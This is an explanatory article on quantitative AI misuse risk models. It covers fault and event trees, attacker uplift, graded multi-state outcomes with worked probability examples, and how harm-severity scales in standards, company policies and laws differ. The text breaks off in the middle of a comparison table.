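# Graded Harm Severity and Partial Attacker Uplift in AI Misuse Risk Models

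## Misuse pathways, fault trees and the yes-or-no top event

A misuse risk model is a structured estimate of how likely people are to cause harm with the help of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and how bad that harm would be. Most such models cover cyberattacks or biological weapons. Many end in one yes-or-no event, such as "a mass-casualty attack occurs", and use everything else in the model to estimate its probability. A graded model replaces that event with ordered levels. The levels can describe the harm, from minor to mass-casualty, or the help the attacker got from the AI system, from a little time saved to assistance without which the attack would very probably have failed.

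Some of the demand for these risk models comes from regulators. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to carry out risk modelling by "state of the art" methods, but does not specify which. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. Two of the main candidates, the fault tree and the event tree, come from the engineering of nuclear plants and other dangerous machinery.

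### Risk as a list of scenarios

AI risk modellers mostly start from a definition that Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed for engineering in general. A risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences are if it happens. Each possible course of events is a scenario *s* with a probability *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole list of them:

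R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is large in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. Safeguards such as the liner can make a risk as small as one likes, but never zero. In AI work the hazard is often a capability of the model, according to the glossary of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). A model that can write malicious software is a hazard in this sense, even if no one ever uses it to do so.

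The list is often too long to work with, so analysts summarize it. The most common summary is expected harm, which is each scenario's probability multiplied by its consequence, summed over all scenarios. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes that if the probabilities are per year, the result is a loss per year, in euros or whatever unit measures the damage. Kaplan and Garrick distrusted this number as a definition of risk. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of a million deaths has the same expected harm as one certain death a year, and few people would call those the same risk. They preferred a curve that gives, for every amount of damage, the probability of that much or more (the exceedance probability). Analysts build it by sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst.

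No list of scenarios is complete, so Kaplan and Garrick added a row called "other", with its own probability, for those nobody has thought of.

### Fault trees

A fault tree is a way of finding the probability of an unwanted outcome, called the top event. The analyst starts from the top event and works backwards to the combinations of smaller events that would cause it. Events that the analyst does not break down further are called basic events. Gates connect the levels of the tree. A fault passes upward through an AND gate only if all the events below it occur, while an OR gate requires just one of them. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use the method on a large scale, to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident.

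Take a small misuse example. The top event is "a criminal group encrypts a company's files and demands a ransom". The group needs malicious software that works, and it needs a way into the company's network. It can get in through an unrepaired flaw in the company's systems or by tricking an employee with a fraudulent email (phishing). That gives three basic events:

- the group obtains working malicious software: probability 0.8
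- a flaw lets the group in: 0.1
- a phishing email lets the group in: 0.4

The two ways in sit under an OR gate. The group stays out only if both fail, so the probability of entry is 1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.46. Entry and software sit under an AND gate, where the probabilities multiply, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.368, a little more than one time in three. Apart from its labels, this tree is the same as one that *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) uses for a road trip, which fails if the phone fails and either the engine or the battery does too.

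This arithmetic assumes that the basic events are independent, which is doubtful for attackers. Suppose half of all groups are skilled, with a probability of 1.0 of having working software and 0.8 of getting in, while the other half have probabilities of only 0.6 and 0.12. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.46, but the average success rate is 0.436 instead of 0.368, because the groups that are good at one step are also good at the other. Jackson and colleagues write that most current AI risk models assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified. Independence also gets harder to check as a model grows, because going from five parameters to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from ten to forty-five.

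One repair is to define each step's probability as conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The product is then exactly the probability that every step succeeds, but analysts still have to estimate the conditional probabilities. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this approach for biological attacks and estimate the probabilities separately for each class of attacker.

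### Event trees

An event tree runs the other way. It begins with one starting event and branches forward, usually at yes-or-no questions, until each branch reaches an outcome. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, sketch one that begins when a company releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model able to devise convincing phishing schemes. Do attackers adapt it? Do existing defences detect the attack? If they miss it, does critical infrastructure fail? Touzet and colleagues give no probabilities. With invented ones of 0.5 for adaptation, 0.6 for detection and 0.05 for infrastructure failure, the tree has four ends:

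| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody adapts the model for attacks | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Attackers adapt it and defences detect the attack | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Defences miss the attack, infrastructure holds: minor disruption | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Defences miss the attack, infrastructure fails: widespread power failure | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 | 0.01 |

Analysts often combine the two diagrams, using a fault tree to calculate the probability at one of the event tree's branches. For grading, it matters that the event tree ends in several outcomes of different severity, even though every question along the way has a yes-or-no answer, while an ordinary fault tree has only one top event. If an analyst picks "widespread power failure" as the top event, the fault tree gives its probability, 0.01, but leaves out the 0.19 probability of minor disruption.

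### Attackers, baselines and uplift

Misuse models have to account for an adversary who, unlike a valve or a pump, means to cause harm and can learn. Touzet and colleagues point out that an attacker's first hundred failures inform the next attempt. The models also have to include the AI developer, the safeguards and the target.

Attackers range from hobbyists to the intelligence services of large states. The developer decides what the AI system can do and who can use it. Access may be limited to a few vetted customers, open to anyone with an account, or open to everyone if the developer publishes the model's internal parameters (its "weights"). Safeguards such as refusals, automatic filters, account bans and identity checks are meant to stop or weaken misuse, but users can remove some of them once the weights are public. The target is whoever suffers the harm, and it usually has its own defences.

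Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this cast into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Anterola and colleagues merge the first two into a yearly number of attempts *N*, so that for each type of attack

expected harm = N × P × h

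where *P* is the probability of success and *h* the average harm per success.

The baseline is the value of any of these quantities, or of the whole product, without the AI system. Uplift is how much the system improves the attacker's prospects over that baseline. In the ransom example, suppose an AI system writes better phishing emails and raises their success rate from 0.4 to 0.6. The probability of entry rises from 0.46 to 0.64, and the probability of the top event rises from 0.368 to 0.512, an uplift of about 14 percentage points. If there are 100 attempts a year and each success costs $1 million, expected annual harm rises from $36.8 million to $51.2 million. If the system also doubles the number of attempts, expected annual harm rises to $102.4 million. More of the increase then comes from the number of attacks than from their higher success rate, which is why Murray and colleagues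 estimate the two separately.

The same terms appear in a published estimate of a much larger harm. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* puts the baseline probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15% a year. If AI systems gave certain kinds of help with making pathogens and planning an attack, the probability might rise to 1.0%, an increase the report equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The expected harm depends on that figure as much as on the two percentages.

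Baselines are less reliable than they seem. Murray and colleagues build theirs from historical records and case studies, but Jackson and colleagues warn that attacks without AI are becoming hard to find, because AI use in ordinary operations goes unrecorded. Estimates of uplift also depend on the reference point. OpenAI measures the help its models give in biology against the tools available in 2021. Compared with last year's AI models, the same new model would look far less dangerous.

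### What the yes-or-no top event leaves out

Engineers had good reasons for using a single top event. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) observes that people agree much more easily on what counts as complete failure than on what counts as success. Nobody disputes that an airliner crashing in flames is a failure. Partial failures are also harder to model. A valve that opens halfway, for example, is harder to model than one that stays shut. The method can also cover a whole system with few trees. Analysts of the Minuteman missile used three, one for each undesired event.

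The same handbook gives the example of a man who wants to arrive at his office at 8:30. He may arrive at 8:45 after some congestion, at 9:00, or much later with a damaged car, or he may die on the road. Vesely and colleagues place these outcomes on a line from total success to complete failure and explain that fault tree analysis deals with the catastrophic end. A fault tree contains only the faults that contribute to its top event, so a tree for the fatal crash leaves out the traffic jam that would only make him late.

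A yes-or-no top event loses little information when a machine's partial failures are only nuisances, but in AI misuse, intermediate outcomes can cause a lot of harm. Suppose the top event is "an attack kills 1,000 people or more". In one situation, each year carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 2,000 people and a 1-in-100 chance of a local poisoning that kills 20. In another, the large attack is equally likely, but the chance of the local poisoning is 1 in 5. Expected deaths are 2.2 a year in the first situation and 6 in the second. The top event has a probability of 0.001 in both, so a safeguard that reduced the chance of the poisoning from 1 in 5 to 1 in 100 would appear to have no effect.

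In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that causes at least 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several capabilities that were hypothetical at the time. The fivefold rise is informative, but an epidemic with 90,000 deaths counts as a "no", the same as a failed attempt or a year with no attempt, and one with ten million deaths counts the same as one with 100,000.

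Recording only whether the top event happened misrepresents near misses most of all. Kaplan and Garrick treat years without an occurrence as evidence of how frequent an event is, so a longer record without one lowers the estimate. If an attack fails at the last step, the analyst must still count that year as one without an occurrence. This lowers the estimated frequency, even though an attack that nearly succeeded is clearly bad news.

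The attacker's side has the same difficulty. Suppose an attack needs a plan, materials and a means of delivery, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1, so that one attempt in a thousand succeeds. If an AI system raises the first probability to 0.8, success becomes four times as likely, but 99.6% of attempts still fail. Saying that the system helped suggests that it put the attack within reach, while saying that it didn't help ignores the fourfold increase. Anterola and colleagues describe this pattern in biology, where even a great deal of help with information may add little to the probability of success while the physical steps remain hard.

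AI companies' own safety thresholds still require a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI's biology threshold depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and Anthropic's depends on whether it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Jackson and colleagues object that such phrases lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Anthropic itself concedes, in April 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 quoted by Anterola and colleagues, that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower of its two thresholds.

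So there are two things to grade, the help an attacker receives and the harm that results, and they do not rise and fall together. A novice who could never have written malicious software may get all of it from an AI system and go on to encrypt one small firm's files, which is decisive help and modest harm. An expert team that lacked only a minor detail may get that detail and kill thousands. In the formula for expected harm, help usually acts on the number of attempts and their chance of success, while severity is the harm per success. (AI can raise that last term too, for instance by finding a more damaging target, and the resulting harm still has to be measured separately from the help.)

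The companies' cyber thresholds show how easily help to the attacker and harm to the victim get mixed. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model gives enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale", which combines help and harm in a single test. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could meet OpenAI's threshold but not yet Google DeepMind's. Safeguards also act on either help or harm, and an analyst using one mixed scale could not tell the two effects apart. If a model refuses to write a phishing email, the attacker has less help, but a successful attack by other means does as much damage as before. Good offline backups reduce the damage without changing how much help the attacker gets.

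## What it means to give a top event several ordered states

Reliability engineers had the same problem with machines. A power station running at half capacity is neither fully working nor broken, but a two-state model has to classify it as one or the other. In the late 1970s, several engineers and statisticians worked out the mathematics of machines whose parts and overall performance can have more than two states. This mathematics also applies to misuse if one treats the attack as the machine and the harm as its output.

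### The structure function

The gates of an ordinary fault tree together define a structure function. This is a rule that takes the state of every basic event (1 if it occurs, 0 if it doesn't) and gives the state of the top event. A graded structure function does the same with more states. If an attack depends on *n* causes, such as the attacker's skill or the quality of the malicious software, and cause *i* is in state xᵢ, then

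φ(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = j, where j is one of 0, 1, …, M

Here *j* is the severity level of the outcome, from 0 (no harm) to M (the worst level on the scale).

Caldarola (1979), in *Fault Tree Analysis with Multistate Components*, points out that an AND gate outputs the minimum of its inputs and an OR gate outputs the maximum. Both operations also work with more than two ordered states, so they are the obvious choice for graded gates. Barlow and Wu (1978), in *Coherent Systems with Multi-State Components*, use only these two operations to define a system's state. In their model, a system is in the state of the worst component in its best path, where a path is a minimal set of components that can make the system work.

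The ransom attack from the previous section has two such paths, because the criminals need working software and either an unrepaired flaw or a phishing email. Suppose the software is in state 2, the flaw in state 0 and the phishing email in state 1. The path through the flaw reaches level min(2, 0) = 0, and the phishing path reaches level min(2, 1) = 1. The attack therefore reaches level 1, the higher of the two.

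*Multistate coherent systems* (El-Neweihi, Proschan and Sethuraman, 1978) took a broader approach and allowed any rule that satisfies certain axioms. *Multistate Reliability Models* (El-Neweihi, 1980) lists them. Improving a component must never make the machine worse (monotonicity), and if all components are in state *j*, the machine must be too. Every component must also matter at every level, meaning that for each level *j* there must be some situation in which the machine is at *j* only if that component is.

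These axioms admit many more rules than Barlow and Wu's definition, which for two components leaves only the minimum and the maximum, however many states there are. El-Neweihi and Proschan (1978), in *Multistate Reliability Models*, count more than 12 rules that satisfy the axioms for two components with three states each. So calling a gate "AND" or "OR" no longer specifies what it does. Even "at least *k* of the *n* components work" has several competing definitions in the graded case, though it has only one in the yes-or-no case, according to *Algebraic and topological tools for the analysis of domination theory* (2026).

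Monotonicity is the axiom most open to doubt in misuse. More help usually means more harm, but a group that could have carried out a small attack might get an ambitious plan from an AI system, attempt a large attack instead, and fail. Caldarola's method can handle such reversals because it doesn't require the tree to be monotone. But the results below do require it, so an analyst who relies on them should first check that no cause increases harm in some cases and reduces it in others.

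### Splitting a graded event into yes-or-no events

Any graded outcome can be written as a sum of yes-or-no events of the form "level *j* or worse":

φ = [φ ≥ 1] + [φ ≥ 2] + … + [φ ≥ M]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. On a scale that runs to 3, an attack at level 2 gives 1 + 1 + 0. The events are nested, because every attack that reaches level 2 has also reached level 1. Their probabilities are the exceedance probabilities, and subtracting neighbours gives the probability of ending at exactly one level:

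P(φ = j) = P(φ ≥ j) − P(φ ≥ j + 1)

An analyst can therefore replace one graded top event with M ordinary ones without losing information. The split also helps calculate expected harm, because the analyst can then assign each level its own amount of damage.

The work needed for the split depends on the gates. Under Barlow and Wu's definition, the same yes-or-no tree works for every level. To find whether the attack reaches level 2, an analyst only needs to check whether each cause is in state 2 or higher, then evaluate the yes-or-no tree with those answers. Engineers call such a model binary-imaged.

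Other models need a different tree for each level. *Reliability Analysis of a Multi-State Truly-Threshold System* (Rushdi and Ghaleb, 2023) gives the example of an aircraft with four engines, each in state 0, 1 or 2. The aircraft reaches level 1 if the engine states add up to at least 2, level 2 if they add up to at least 4, and level 3 if they add up to at least 6. It can therefore reach level 3 with three engines in state 2 and one in state 0, or with two in state 2 and two in state 1. There are ten minimal combinations of engine states for level 3, 19 for level 2 and ten for level 1. Because engines in state 1 count towards level 3, knowing only which engines are in state 2 is not enough to tell whether the aircraft reaches that level.

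In *Continuous Multistate Structure Functions*, Block and Savits extend the decomposition from a finite number of levels to continuous scales, which would suit a model that counts deaths or dollars directly. Most misuse models group the harm into a few classes, and choosing the boundaries between them is a separate decision.

### A worked example: help and skill

In this example, an attack depends on two causes. The help *U* the attacker gets from an AI system is in state 0 (none), 1 (partial) or 2 (full), with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The attacker's own skill *R* is also in state 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. For now, the two are independent. The probabilities are invented, and so are the two rules in the table, which turn help and skill into a harm level from 0 to 2.

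Under the minimum rule, the outcome is the lower of *U* and *R*. Under the sum rule, help and skill can substitute for each other. The outcome is level 2 if *U* + *R* is at least 3, level 1 if it is 2, and level 0 otherwise.

| Help U | Skill R | Probability | Level, minimum rule | Level, sum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.420 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.210 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.070 | 0 | 1 |
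| 1 | 0 | 0.150 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.075 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.025 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.030 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.015 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.005 | 2 | 2 |

Adding up the rows gives the probability of each level:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule | 0.880 | 0.115 | 0.005 |
| Sum rule | 0.780 | 0.175 | 0.045 |

The worst outcome is nine times as likely under the sum rule, even though the attackers and the AI system are the same. El-Neweihi's survey states a theorem that every rule in this family lies between the minimum and the maximum. Under the maximum rule, the worst outcome has probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145, so the choice of gate alone can change this probability from 0.005 to 0.145.

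The choice of rule is a factual claim about attacks. The minimum rule treats help and skill as separate bottlenecks, so no amount of AI assistance makes up for low skill. It also implies that nobody can do any harm without the AI system, because U = 0 always gives level 0, and this is false for most attacks. Under the sum rule, a highly skilled attacker without help still reaches level 1. The probability of any harm then rises from 0.10 without the AI system to 0.22 with it, and the probability of the worst harm (level 2) rises from zero to 0.045.

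Now suppose the analyst has to record help as a yes or a no, while skill keeps its three states. Partial help must then count either as none or as full:

| | Exact probability of level 2 | Partial help counted as none | Partial help counted as full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| Sum rule | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.120 |

Under the minimum rule, which is the binary-imaged case, counting partial help as none causes no error because only full help can lead to level 2. Under the sum rule, both codings give the wrong figure. Counting partial help as none leaves out the highly skilled attackers who needed only partial help (0.025), while counting it as full wrongly adds the moderately skilled attackers who got only partial help (0.075). The two results differ by a factor of six, and the exact figure lies between them.

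The error also affects estimates of a safeguard's effect. If a filter turned half of all full help into partial help, the probabilities of *U* would become 0.70, 0.275 and 0.025. Under the sum rule, the probability of the worst outcome would fall by one sixth, from 0.045 to 0.0375. An analyst who counts partial help as none would report that the filter had halved the risk, and one who counts it as full would report no effect.

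### When help and skill are not independent

All these numbers are based on the assumption that skilled and unskilled attackers get the same help, which may be wrong. Experts may get more help if they know better what to ask and how to check the answers, but beginners may use AI systems more because they have more to learn. The next table keeps the probabilities of *U* and *R* the same and changes only who gets the help.

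| Who gets the help | Level 2, minimum rule | Level 2, sum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally (independence) | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| The most skilled attackers get the most | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Only attackers with no skill get any | 0 | 0 |

When help goes first to the most skilled attackers, the worst outcome becomes ten times as likely under the minimum rule and a little more than twice as likely under the sum rule. Separate surveys of how much help people get and how skilled attackers are would not be enough to distinguish these cases. That requires measuring help and skill in the same people, or at least estimating help separately for each class of attacker.

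Caldarola suggests a way of putting such dependence into a tree. In a power supply where a generator failure can bring down the external network, and vice versa, the analyst merges the two into one "super-component" with four states, one for each combination of working and failed. Help and skill would likewise become one cause with nine states, the rows of the first table. The analyst would then have to estimate eight free probabilities, instead of the two for *U* and two for *R* that are enough when the causes are independent.

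### Three ways of building grading into a model

**One multi-state tree.** The most direct method is to let every gate handle several states. Caldarola considered inventing new gates for this and chose to keep the ordinary ones. Each state of a cause gets its own yes-or-no variable, with the restriction that exactly one of them is true at any time. Under the sum rule, the worst outcome is then

(U₂ AND R₂) OR (U₂ AND R₁) OR (U₁ AND R₂)

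where U₂ means "help is in state 2", and so on. Six yes-or-no variables have 64 combinations, but the restrictions leave only the nine that can occur. The three brackets exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to 0.045.

The method also works for unordered states. Caldarola's example is an electrical switch that can be intact, stuck open or stuck closed. *Coherent systems with multistate components* (Caldarola, 1980) extends the definition of a coherent system to this kind of algebra and gives a faster algorithm for the monotone case, which cut computing time by a factor of about 20 in one test.

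**Several nested yes-or-no trees.** An analyst can also draw one ordinary tree for "level 1 or worse", another for "level 2 or worse", and so on, and analyze them with existing software. Wood (1985) showed how to describe multi-state systems with yes-or-no variables so that standard fault tree algorithms apply to them.

The basic events are no longer independent, which complicates the calculation. Under the sum rule, the worst outcome occurs if either "full help and at least some skill" or "at least some help and full skill" is true. Their probabilities are 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 and 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. An OR gate that treats them as independent gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.0494 instead of the correct 0.045. Dang and colleagues explain that calculating gate by gate is correct only if the inputs to each gate are independent, and inputs that share causes generally aren't. The usual remedy is to convert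 the tree into a binary decision diagram, which can take exponentially long in the worst case but is fast in practice.

In this example a change of basic events is enough. Let one event be "the attacker gets some help" (0.30) and another "the help is full, given that there is some" (0.05/0.30 = 1/6). Do the same for skill, with 0.40 and 0.10/0.40 = 1/4. The worst outcome now requires some help, some skill, and at least one of the two at its highest state:

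0.30 × 0.40 × (1 − 5/6 × 3/4) = 0.045

So an ordinary fault tree can reproduce the graded answer exactly. The error in the earlier table came from merging partial help with an adjacent level, and an analyst can avoid it by asking two yes-or-no questions about help instead of one.

Separate trees can also give contradictory probabilities. If different experts estimate the inputs for different levels, "level 2 or worse" may come out more likely than "level 1 or worse", an impossible result that a single multi-state tree cannot produce.

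**A yes-or-no event in the middle.** The third method keeps the yes-or-no top event and attaches an event tree to it. The diagram looks like a bow tie, with causes on the left, the top event as the knot, and consequences on the right. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) sketches one for AI misuse, in which the top event is a model giving information on how to create dangerous bioweapons. The causes include dangerous training data and a lack of fine-tuning before release, and the consequences include making and using the weapons.

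In the worked example, such a knot would be "the attacker gets some help", with probability 0.30. Under the sum rule, the chance of the worst outcome is 0.10 after partial help and 0.40 after full help. Since five sixths of those who get help get only partial help, the average is 0.15, and 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045, the same answer as before. However, this bow-tie leaves out highly skilled attackers who cause level 1 harm without help, with probability 0.07, because they never pass through the knot. To include this baseline, an analyst has to choose a later knot, such as "an attack begins", or add the baseline separately.

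### When the three give the same numbers

If all three models use the same structure function and the same joint probabilities for the causes, they must give the same results, because they add up the same combinations in a different order. In practice, their results differ when something changes and the analyst updates only part of the model. Suppose a new AI system changes the probabilities of *U* from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, while skill and the sum rule stay the same.

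| Model | Level 2, old AI system | Level 2, new AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-state tree | 0.045 | 0.110 |
| Nested trees, shared causes handled correctly | 0.045 | 0.110 |
| Nested trees, calculated as if independent | 0.049 | 0.126 |
| Bow-tie, right-hand side estimated again | 0.045 | 0.110 |
| Bow-tie, right-hand side left as it was | 0.045 | 0.075 |

In the last row, the analyst has raised the share of attackers who get help from 0.30 to 0.50 but kept the old average of 0.15 for what happens next. The new system gives a larger share of those attackers full help, so the correct average is now 0.22. The bow-tie misses about a third of the risk under the new system because a yes-or-no top event records only whether an attacker got help, not how much.

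Nuclear risk analysts have dealt with this problem for decades. They divide their work into three stages, called Levels 1, 2 and 3, which are different from the severity levels used here. Level 1 uses event trees and fault trees to estimate how often the reactor core suffers damage, which is a yes-or-no event. Level 2 follows each accident through the containment building and sorts the possible releases of radioactive material into categories by size and timing. Level 3 combines the release categories with weather, population and evacuation plans to estimate deaths, illness and contaminated land.

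This works because the output of Level 1 includes more than whether the core was damaged. The analysts sort core-damage accidents into groups, called plant damage states, by conditions that affect the next stage, such as the pressure in the reactor and whether the containment's safety systems still work. They need these groups because one failure can affect both core damage and what follows it. For example, a loss of electric power may damage the core and also disable the equipment that would have limited the release.

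Misuse has the same kind of shared cause. An AI system that helps criminals break into a network may also help them find the files whose loss would hurt most, and a skilled group is better at both. A bow-tie for misuse therefore needs a top event with several states, for example "partial help, low skill" and "full help, high skill". With enough states, the diagram loses no information, but the top event is no longer a yes-or-no event.

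The nuclear precedent is also weaker because almost every very large release from a reactor starts with core damage, which gives engineers an obvious place to divide the analysis. In misuse, the knot could be the moment when the model gives an answer, when the attacker has a working weapon, or when the attack begins. Each choice puts different safeguards on the left and right of the knot. An attacker can also choose the target, which determines much of the severity, before any of these moments. When a pump fails, by contrast, nobody has chosen the weather, which affects how much harm a release does.

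For a model with two or three causes, a single multi-state tree is probably simplest, since the analyst can list every combination and debate each one. It becomes unwieldy with more causes. Ten causes with three states each have 59,049 combinations, compared with 1,024 if each has two states. Nested trees suit an organisation that already has fault tree software and cares about only one or two severity levels. For large models, a bow-tie with a handful of states at its knot looks like the best compromise, because different specialists can work on the attack and on its consequences. They would still have to agree in advance which facts about the attacker to carry over from the attack side to the consequence side.

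## Levels of harm severity and where the lines fall

In the worked examples so far, "level 2" has meant only an outcome worse than level 1. To classify a real attack, an analyst needs a severity scale that defines each level by an amount of harm. The scales now in use differ widely. An attack that kills 60 people falls into the top class on one and the second-lowest class on another.

### What a scale needs

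A severity scale needs a stated unit, such as deaths or dollars. It also needs a rule for which harms to count together, because a single attack, a criminal group's whole campaign and a year's attacks by everyone can fall at very different levels. No outcome can belong to more than one level, and ideally the levels leave no gaps. Every outcome at a higher level must be worse than every outcome at a lower one.

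Analysts can add and multiply deaths and dollars, since 200 deaths are twice as many as 100. Labels such as "minor" and "severe" are ordinal, meaning they only rank outcomes. Numbering them 2 and 4 doesn't make a severe outcome twice as bad as a minor one. Analysts can still use these labels to calculate exceedance probabilities, such as the chance of "level 3 or worse", because those depend only on the order, but they can't calculate a meaningful average.

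The notes to MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of expert judgements about AI risks, include an example of an average severity score. In it, a risk has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm. With the levels numbered from 1 to 5, the average is 2.55. A risk with a 45% chance of minor harm and a 55% chance of substantial harm has the same average but no chance of catastrophic harm.

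Even that tie depends on how the levels are numbered. If they are numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the first risk looks worse, because it scores 2.80 while the second stays at 2.55. If they are numbered 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the second looks worse, at 4.55 against 4.15. All these numberings keep the levels in the same order, so the order alone can't determine which numbering is right. The analyst first has to decide how much harm each level represents.

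### Scales with several levels

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) defines six severity levels in a workbook that applies methods from nuclear power and aerospace to AI systems. Each level begins at the figure shown and ends where the next begins. The last column, which is not in the paper's table, shows what the damage would be at a constant $10 million per death.

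| Level | Deaths | Damage as printed | Damage at $10 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | $200 million |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | $400 billion |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $35 trillion |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | $5,000 trillion |

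The death figures come from multiplying consecutive Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it, starting with 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on, with rounding. Each level therefore covers a proportionally wider range than the one below. Level 1 covers a 20-fold range and level 4 an almost 90-fold range. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this progression to reflect how harm from AI can cascade from a local incident to a global one.

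The $40 billion at level 4 looks like a typo for $400 billion. At level 6, the pattern would give more than all the wealth in the world, so the lower figure there may be deliberate. The column for lost jobs has a clearer error, because level 4 starts at 12 million people out of work for a year or more but level 5 starts at 15,000. Taken literally, the column puts a loss of 20,000 jobs at both level 2 and level 5, so the levels overlap and are out of order.

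MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, has four classes, which also include environmental damage:

| Class | Harm to people | Loss of money |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
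| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Under $100,000 |

The four-class scale suits an engineer who is designing a vehicle and has to prevent even a single death. For AI misuse it is too coarse at the top, because it puts every lethal attack, from one murder to a pandemic, in the same class.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates reports in the AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. A language model rates each report separately for 13 kinds of harm. Ten come from a taxonomy by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The tracker adds psychological harm, damage to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation.

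A closely related scale has the same five names and draws on the same taxonomy. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adapted it for a survey of experts. It covers ten kinds of harm, of which these are two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
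| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

A loss of $50 billion falls in a gap between the top two classes on this scale. The top class originally began at $10 billion, but participants in a pilot test found that too low, partly because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the class below unchanged. They decided against adding a sixth level because they thought it would make the survey harder to answer without adding much precision.

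### Single lines in company policy and law

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets more than one level of model capability but classifies harm only as severe or not.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets a single threshold. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same threshold. The legislature first passed the act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but later amendments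 replaced it with California's.

These laws also define the harm by how it comes about. Under SB 53, it counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. If a human gang directs an AI system through a ransom attack that does $5 billion of damage, the case seems to fall outside the definition, so the line can't serve as a general measure of severity.

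Researchers use the word "catastrophic" for larger harms than these laws do. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the examples of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. The next table places four invented attacks on the scales, assuming the AI system's role meets the conditions of SB 53.

| | 60 deaths | 5,000 deaths | 900,000 deaths | $50 billion in property damage, no deaths |
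|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Top class | Top class | Top class | Top class |
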